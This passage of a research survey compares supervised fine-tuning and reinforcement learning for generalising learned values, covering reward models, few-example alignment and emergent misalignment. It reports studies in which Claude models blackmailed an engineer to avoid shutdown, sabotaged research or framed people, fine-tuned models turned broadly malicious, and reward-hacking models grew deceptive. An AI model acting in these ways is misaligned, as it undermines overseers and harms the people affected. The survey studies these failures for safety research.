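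Unlike a review classifier, a model that represents values may also face another system searching for outputs that it scores too highly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three reward models, which score a language model's answers, all trained on 26 million human or machine comparisons. The largest was the easiest to fool by inserting sentences, and the middle-sized one was generally the most robust.

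Checking whether learned values transfer to a new setting is also harder. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples from the new setting were enough to identify which versions of a fine-tuned model would do well there. For values, those labels would have to be people's judgements about decisions that nobody has demonstrated, and people may disagree.

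## Do language models that learn from demonstrations generalise worse than those trained on rewards?

Many researchers sum up the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If they are right, Russell's argument about rewards and policies extends to language models, and a model that copies good answers should transfer worse than one that learns from a score.

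### Copying answers and earning rewards

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat text generation as a series of actions. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next token to the end of it. A language model is therefore a policy, and SFT minimises the usual logarithmic loss over the tokens of the demonstrated answer.

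In RL the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, takes a group of answers to the same question and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Any correct answer receives the reward, however the model reached it, whereas SFT trains the model only on the demonstrator's words.

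### A card game and a street map

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the first, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. In the second, it had to follow written directions through real streets. Each task had a text version and one with images.

Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. On the street task, the model learned to answer with compass directions but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, from black suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world. Both methods started from the same model, which had already undergone some SFT, and used the same amount of computing power. The rows for new directions give the share of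 correct steps, and the others give success rates.

| Change | Version | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values | Images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions | Text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions | Images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | Images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | Images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

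In every row, SFT made the model worse than it was at the start, while RL made it better. The last row may be based on very few routes, since all three of its percentages are multiples of one eighteenth.

The RL results also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original Llama model on the text card game, every run failed because the model's rambling answers couldn't be scored. RL also failed to restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT. The gains from RL depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. With up to ten attempts, RL improved performance under the new card values by about 6 percentage points, but with one attempt the gain was only 0.5. On the image version of the card game, SFT always performed worse than RL even under the original rules, so that comparison doesn't isolate transfer to new rules.

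### Changing the demonstrations

The card game has the same flaw as the corridor with the red door. The prompt never changes during training, so the rules "use the values in the prompt" and "picture cards are worth 10" fit every example equally well. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that this caused much of the failure. They trained two models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

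They then built a fake version of Sokoban in which the prompt gave new names for the four moves but the game accepted only the old ones. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those that really used new names. It solved 93% of the fake ones, so it was still playing well but ignoring the instructions and using the old names.

Lin, Sang and colleagues tried two changes to the demonstrations. They varied the prompts, by giving the moves random names in each example and the picture cards several different values. They also added written reasoning before each answer. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

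| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, letters for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, original | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

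Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but hardly helped with the card values that Chu and colleagues used. The written reasoning did help with those values, which also require arithmetic with larger numbers.

This is good evidence that SFT can transfer, but weaker evidence that it can without a reward. The reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with RL on the same task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. They also chose which version of each model to report partly by its scores on the changed tasks, which favours every method in the table.

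### Training for longer, on better examples

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some apparent failures to generalise came from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths questions with long, correct solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but some of its other abilities had barely changed or had got worse. Over eight passes, many of the scores for these other abilities fell and then recovered to well above their starting point. By the end, accuracy had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming problems.

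The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Short human-written solutions to the same questions, some with missing steps, lowered the science score to 38% and the programming score to 20%. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised them to 53% and 44%, although the game involves no science or programming. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse.

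They also varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the number of training updates fixed:

| Demonstrations | Passes | Standard maths test | Harder maths test | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 94.9% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 92.9% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |

Training on 2,500 demonstrations eight times worked better than training on 20,000 once, both in maths and elsewhere. With eight passes, cutting the number of demonstrations from 20,000 to 2,500 barely lowered scores on the standard maths test but lowered them by over three points in science and programming. Anyone looking only at the standard test would have missed this loss, though it also showed on the harder maths test.

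SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests when both used the same questions and number of updates. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power in total and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had the larger model's solutions to copy.

The training would have passed a test of reasoning in new subjects, but it also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, even though the demonstrations were all about maths. For the same questions and final solutions, the increase was much larger when the demonstrations included the long reasoning. Models trained on that reasoning justified complying, for example "for educational purposes", in 67% of their responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% for models trained without it and 6% before training.

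### Changing the loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, kept the demonstrations and changed the training rule. They began by rewriting the gradient of the SFT loss as if the model were learning from its own answers:

∇L = −E[(1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇ ln π(y|x)].

The average is over answers y that the model might write to question x, y* is the demonstrated answer, and 1[y = y*] is 1 for an exact copy and 0 otherwise. SFT therefore resembles RL that rewards only exact copies, with a larger reward the less likely the model was to produce them. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the model fit unlikely answers too closely.

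Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by p, the probability the model already gives that token. A network computes a raw score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary SFT raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p, and dynamic fine-tuning raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). Switching to dynamic fine-tuning reduces this factor from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50%, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%.

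Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths solutions. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with the new method. On a set of Olympiad problems, SFT lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the new method raised it to 27.1%. These tests were harder than the training data but still in mathematics, so they are weak evidence of how well the models transfer to other fields. The solutions also came from the same family of datasets as the ones that harmed performance in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, so part of the new method's gain may come from ignoring bad demonstrations.

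Dynamic fine-tuning could be a poor choice for learning values because it would give almost no weight to the demonstrations that are least likely under the model. If someone wants something unusual, those demonstrations are the most informative. An example is the first walk to the left after the red door has moved.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually learns from several answers to each question and SFT from only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths questions, then tested it on five sets of maths problems and twelve sets of other questions, including science, planning and Chinese exams.

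RL, with eight answers per question, raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, Hou and colleagues first used one correct answer to each question that had one, about 15,000 demonstrations in total. Some came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and some from the version of Qwen2.5-7B they had already trained with RL. Whatever the mixture, SFT scored between 49 and 52 in maths, about the same as RL, but between 35 and 40 on the other tests.

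SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored less than a point below RL in maths and nine points below it elsewhere. Since the methods were about equal in distribution, this comparison comes close to measuring effective robustness directly.

Hou and colleagues then changed the set of demonstrations in stages. They first removed the questions that the model had never solved during RL, which left about 10,000. This improved transfer slightly despite reducing the amount of data. Next they included as many correct answers to each question as RL had produced, about 39,600 in total, and the score on the other tests came close to RL's. Finally they added about 98,600 wrong answers to match the total number that RL had learned from. With these roughly 138,000 demonstrations, SFT could match RL in both maths and the other subjects. The table shows average scores outside maths, where RL scored 43.8.

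| Source of the demonstrations | About 15,000 | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 10% from the RL-trained model | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| 50% from the RL-trained model | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 90% from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| All from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

The best mixture scored slightly higher than RL, but the gap is small compared with each score's standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

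The wrong answers may have helped because much of their reasoning seems to have been sound. Hou and colleagues used two other models to grade the reasoning in samples of these answers. One graded it correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones made little difference.

The source of the demonstrations mattered at least as much as their number. Training on nine times as many answers from Qwen3-14B added less than two points. SFT matched RL only when a large share of the demonstrations came from a model trained with RL, so the reward had already shaped the answers that SFT copied.

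Two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for most of the original gap between RL and SFT. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, RL scored 45.7% and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. On the other ten tests, the averages at about 15,000 demonstrations are 44.7 for RL, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers and 44.5 for the best mixture. A good choice of demonstrations had therefore nearly closed the gap on those tests before the researchers added any more.

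### Rare ways of solving a problem

Hou and colleagues argue that more demonstrations help because they cover more methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138 different methods, from factoring to graph theory. A few were very common and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A method used in one solution in a thousand would appear about 15 times in 15,000 demonstrations and 138 times in 138,000, so only the larger set would cover it.

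The common methods may be enough for the maths tests, but questions in other subjects may need rare ones. The dataset with one answer per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and the dataset with eight answers per question covered 132. Models trained on larger datasets used the rare methods more often in the two MMLU-Pro tests and solved more questions with them.

To test whether the rare methods were responsible, Hou and colleagues trained a model on solutions that used only the common ones. Its correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions used a rare method 40 times, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range. The model therefore picks up rare methods from the demonstrations, but this comparison doesn't establish how much of the overall improvement they explain. Answers in the wrong form could affect these counts too.

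They also proved a version of the claim for a very simple neural network. Each question has K methods that lead to a correct answer, and a training question contains clues to all of them. The demonstrations mostly use one method. Networks trained with SFT and RL both do well on the training questions. In a new setting, a question contains the clue to just one method, which may be rare in the demonstrations. The SFT network almost always succeeds if at least 1/ln K of the demonstrations used that method, but at most half the time if 1/K or fewer did. With 1,000 methods, these thresholds are about one in seven and one in a thousand. The RL network learns all the methods because RL rewards every correct one equally.

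If this account is right, a team can have enough demonstrations for the training domain but too few for transfer. Progress in maths would not reveal the shortage, because one common method is enough there. More demonstrations can fix this problem only if they contain new methods, whereas they cannot fix the failures of maximum likelihood that Joshi and colleagues constructed. Hou and colleagues found that training on a smaller set of answers, repeated to keep the amount of training about the same, led to worse transfer than training on the full set.

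That seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps more than variety. But their demonstrations were long and hard to learn from in one pass, and they too found that more distinct examples helped when the number of passes stayed the same.

### Rewards from an answer checker

In all of these experiments, the RL reward came from a program that checked whether the sum equalled 24 or the final answer matched the known one, and was not inferred from people. The experiments therefore compare copying demonstrations with training on an almost exactly correct reward. A learned reward can work much worse than the true one, as it did for Fu and colleagues' injured ant.

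The two methods also need different training data. RL used no demonstrated solutions on these questions, only questions with checkable answers. SFT needed up to 138,000 solutions, which would be impractical to collect from people. These figures don't measure how many human demonstrations are needed to infer a reward good enough for RL.

Sun and van der Schaar describe most uses of language models as decision problems whose reward is missing. Nobody has a rule that measures helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers must build the reward from data about people. One option is to infer it from demonstrated answers with an IRL algorithm such as AIRL.

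One advantage of text for IRL is that the dynamics are known exactly. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that knowing the dynamics can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The model can also practise as much as needed without a robot or a simulator.

But the main argument that rewards transfer is weaker for text. Russell expected a reward to stay valid when the dynamics change, and in plain text they never do. Potential shaping, which misled the robot when its buttons were swapped, is harmless for the same reason. The prompts do change, however, so an inferred reward has to score answers to questions that no one demonstrated. Like a cloned policy, it therefore depends on how well a neural network generalises. Russell's argument could matter again for a language model that operates software or websites, because the same action may have different effects in different places.

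### Explicit and implicit reward models

Judgements about which of two answers is better provide another source of rewards, and they allow a comparison without an answer checker. A reward model r learns from them by minimising

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in reward into a probability. An explicit reward model adds a layer to a language model, which computes a score from its internal representation of the question and answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains the policy itself. The policy then contains an implicit reward,

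r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer first. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons between the two on data like the training set, and in over 90% on data from other sources. On those other sources, the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. This is another case in which two methods with the same training data and similar in-distribution accuracy differ in reliability.

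The difference also affected later training. Lin, Seto and colleagues used each kind of reward model to judge new answers from a small DPO-trained model, and trained the small model further on those judgements. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit model must also learn to write good answers, not just recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit one. It could not produce a single correct route itself,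 so poor writing ability doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers think implicit rewards generalise worse because they depend more on the exact words. Training that makes "Yes, of course" more likely may leave the probability of "Certainly" unchanged, or even lower it, because the tokens are different. An explicit reward model scores the internal representation, which may be nearly the same for both. In tests with six language models, explicit rewards usually generalised better when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language.

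When the subject changed to maths or programming, the implicit models did as well as the separate reward model or better. This is compatible with the results of Lin, Seto and colleagues, who tested mainly chat, instructions and summaries. A paraphrase doesn't change the right judgement, but a new subject requires judgements that the training data did not contain. Changing the subject is therefore closer to what happens when a model applies learned values to a new decision.

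## How few examples can give a language model values that hold in new situations?

If a pretrained language model can already represent people's values, a small number of demonstrations might be enough to make it act on those values, even in situations the demonstrations don't cover. This idea became popular after an experiment with 1,000 examples.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, and used SFT to train it on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with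 people.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from early 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, although those examples were machine-written and probably worse than LIMA's.

"Alignment" here meant behaving like a helpful assistant. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved harmful requests. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. For example, it recommended a medicine to a user who planned to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog.

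Zhou and colleagues also checked 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data. Four of the answers failed, compared with six out of 50 for a random sample of prompts. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate loss of reliability.

Their other experiments suggest that the choice of examples mattered more than the number. With a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the results, but better answers and more varied prompts did. The original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges in six out of ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In CoinRun, too, adding a few examples of the missing kind, with the coin moved, made a large difference.

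### Style, skill and opinions

People's preferences between answers can be a poor measure of what a model has learned. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths solutions. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, and the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answer 84.4% of the time.

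In the same experiments, style and format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while accuracy on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with more data. A similar gap could be dangerous when a model learns values. The model might need only a hundred examples to sound considerate but far more to work out what a considerate person would do, and a judge who responds to tone would not notice the difference.

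Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a more exact form. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program might contain a few training examples, a small change to the weights or a prompt. On this definition, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many complex tasks possible with very short programs. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the maths, translation and instruction-following tasks tested. However, models with only pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance. Post-training reduced the required length by several orders of magnitude.

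Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "adapting" rather than "aligning" for models, to avoid confusion with AI safety. The distinction matters here because the score averages over one fixed distribution of inputs. In the corridor with the red door, "go right" is a very short program that scores perfectly but is still the wrong goal.

Demonstrations can also teach unintended opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through training and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of general tasks, instead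 raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

Further training on a standard set of preferences usually changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such data tend to express nearly the same values. When they built preference data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, later training could change a model's positions. The effect of early demonstrations can therefore last simply because later data contain little information about the relevant values. These results concern opinions expressed in conversation, and a model may act differently from how it talks.

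### Teaching a model to refuse and to explain why

In fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the models relied on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining, partly from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

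Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model took a misaligned action in scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers first tried training on situations much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take it. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

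They then changed the answers by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote the demonstrations, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the demonstrations still resisted every temptation, but it was more likely to reason about its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. The best version of these data lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

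Another dataset put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval, and Claude advises on the decision. Claude has no tools in these conversations and no temptation to resist. It also wrote the data itself, as follows:

1. It divided its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, into sections and invented difficult situations for each.
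2. It drafted the user's message, then reviewed and rewrote it.
3. It answered the message, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
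|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, messages not rewritten | Not stated | 2% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | Not stated | 19% |

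A low rate might mean only that a model has learned to pass this particular test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on scenarios like the test. Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

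Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents instead of demonstrations. They trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary chats. Although the texts did not target the test scenarios, a large collection of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The method transferred well but needed a lot of data, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

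### What made the small dataset work

The two best models scored about the same on the temptation scenarios, but the one trained on the advice data did better on other evaluations, with one twenty-eighth as many training tokens. Because the two models had similar scores on the temptation scenarios, comparing them on the other evaluations comes close to measuring effective robustness.

But the datasets differed in more than size, because only the advice answers went through a rewriting step. Without that step, the advice data left the rate at 19%, far worse than the 3% from about ten times as many tokens of reasoned refusals. A small dataset about a different kind of situation therefore had no advantage in itself. To separate the causes, researchers would need to rewrite the refusals in the same way and compare the two kinds of data at several sizes. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons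 with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts probably doesn't explain the differences.

One possible explanation is that reasons narrow down the rule behind an action. A model can fit a set of refusals without reasons by learning to avoid one kind of trap or by becoming more ethical in general. If both rules predict the refusals equally well, more refusals won't help distinguish them. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer with careful ethical reasoning is three times as likely under the general rule as under the narrow one. Three such answers would multiply the odds of the general rule by 27.

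The reasons can't fully explain the result, because training on the larger set of temptation scenarios, which also included reasons, led to worse results on the broader assessment. Training on situations unlike the test may also have helped. A model can't learn to recognise a test about blackmail from advice about power grids, so any improvement on that test has to come from learning something more general. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

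The experiment is weaker evidence about learning values from people. A capable model wrote the data, and it had already learned from a large amount of human feedback. Its values came largely from a written constitution, so nobody had to infer them from behaviour. Three million tokens is only about four times the size of the LIMA dataset, so a team of people could conceivably write that much. It is unknown whether their answers would work as well, especially if they disagreed about what was right.

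Kutasov and colleagues also note that their tests cover a finite set of failures and can't rule out harmful actions in untested scenarios. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and other developers' models may respond differently. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it.

The same company designed the data, the training and the tests, so outside replication would be valuable. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites several other projects in which training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made models more robustly aligned. Those projects are better evidence for using documents than for using the small set of advice.

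### Training on one value at a time

A constitution contains many values, and training on one may change how a model treats the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Some are clearly ethical, such as being considerate towards third parties, while others are closer to style, such as avoiding padding. They trained four Olmo and Qwen base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For SFT, they used 5,000 synthetic examples per value. For DPO, they found enough existing data for 49 of the values and used 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers for each.

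They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how strongly a model follows a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the figure afterwards, the effect of training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

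Training on a value strengthened it by 26% to 42% of the remaining gap on average, depending on the model and method. It also affected untrained values. For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 in absolute terms on the others. The worst side effect was −0.79, which would reduce how often a model followed a value from half the time to about one time in ten.

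Part of this could be an artefact, since every test sets two values against each other and a model trained to put one first will neglect the other. But the researchers paired each value with about 61 others on average, so conflicts with the trained value make up only a small share of the other value's tests.

The side effects were fairly consistent across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76, which suggests they are not noise. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues therefore tried to predict them before training. In one method, the model writes answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, and the researchers average the difference in its internal activations between the two. The resulting direction is called a persona vector. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other.

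The best predictions from activations had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions from the similarity of the values' written descriptions. No measure of this type could exceed 0.89, because it must predict the same effect of honesty on kindness as of kindness on honesty, and the real effects can differ. A designer can therefore learn almost nothing from reading a list of values about which ones will change together. Activations give better predictions but still leave most of the variation unexplained.

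The same measure helped predict which combinations of values models would keep to under pressure. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, using 12,000 pairs of answers for each set. They then inserted a reply that violated the values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Because the amount of data was the same for every set, it can't explain the differences in reliability, which appear to come partly from the choice of values.

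These experiments don't show how side effects change with fewer examples, because the number of examples for each value was fixed. They also test chat responses to written dilemmas, and another language model judges the responses. Still, they show that even good values can have unwanted effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which models trained to be warmer made more factual errors and flattered users more.

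### Narrow datasets that cause broad harm

Betley and colleagues found a much more harmful kind of spread in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when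 asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The model's activations also support this. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, they found a feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". It was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models.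 They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that so little training has such a wide effect because pretraining has already given the model a malicious character, so the model doesn't have to build one from thousands of pieces of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task, but the paper doubts that existing explanations apply beyond the datasets they were based on.

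Training on bad examples does not always cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit the grading of real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Training on natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. This matters for learning from people, because their demonstrations contain ordinary mistakes rather than 6,000 consistently bad answers.

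### Why a wide effect may not be a reliable one

Modest amounts of advice data and insecure code both changed behaviour far beyond the training situations. If the persona explanation is right, both may have worked by selecting a character already available from pretraining. In that case, a modest number of examples can change behaviour broadly, but they don't guarantee that the model has selected the character its designer had in mind.

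The insecure code examples have the same ambiguity as the corridor, because "write insecure code when asked for code" and "act maliciously" both fit every example. A designer might well have expected the model to learn the narrow rule, and testing it on more programming requests would not have revealed the broad one. Demonstrations of good behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way, as the bare refusals of temptation were.

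The effects of narrow training can also be wide but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it affected answers to some test questions much more than others. Activations recorded before the training helped predict which ones, much as they helped predict the spread of values. An average over a small set of questions may therefore poorly predict how a model will respond to the next one.

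Superficial features of the data can make an effect look more robust than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore the model's good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They studied one model, mostly on one subject, and judged it mainly on eight questions, so these results may not generalize.

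Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. This is encouraging for repairing models, but good behaviour learned from a small dataset may be just as easy to undo. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the gains from documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning. However, that training used environments designed to make the model harmless, so it offered little reward for departing from what the model had learned. A harder test would reward misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to be enough in that case.

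## What can be done when human demonstrations are scarce?

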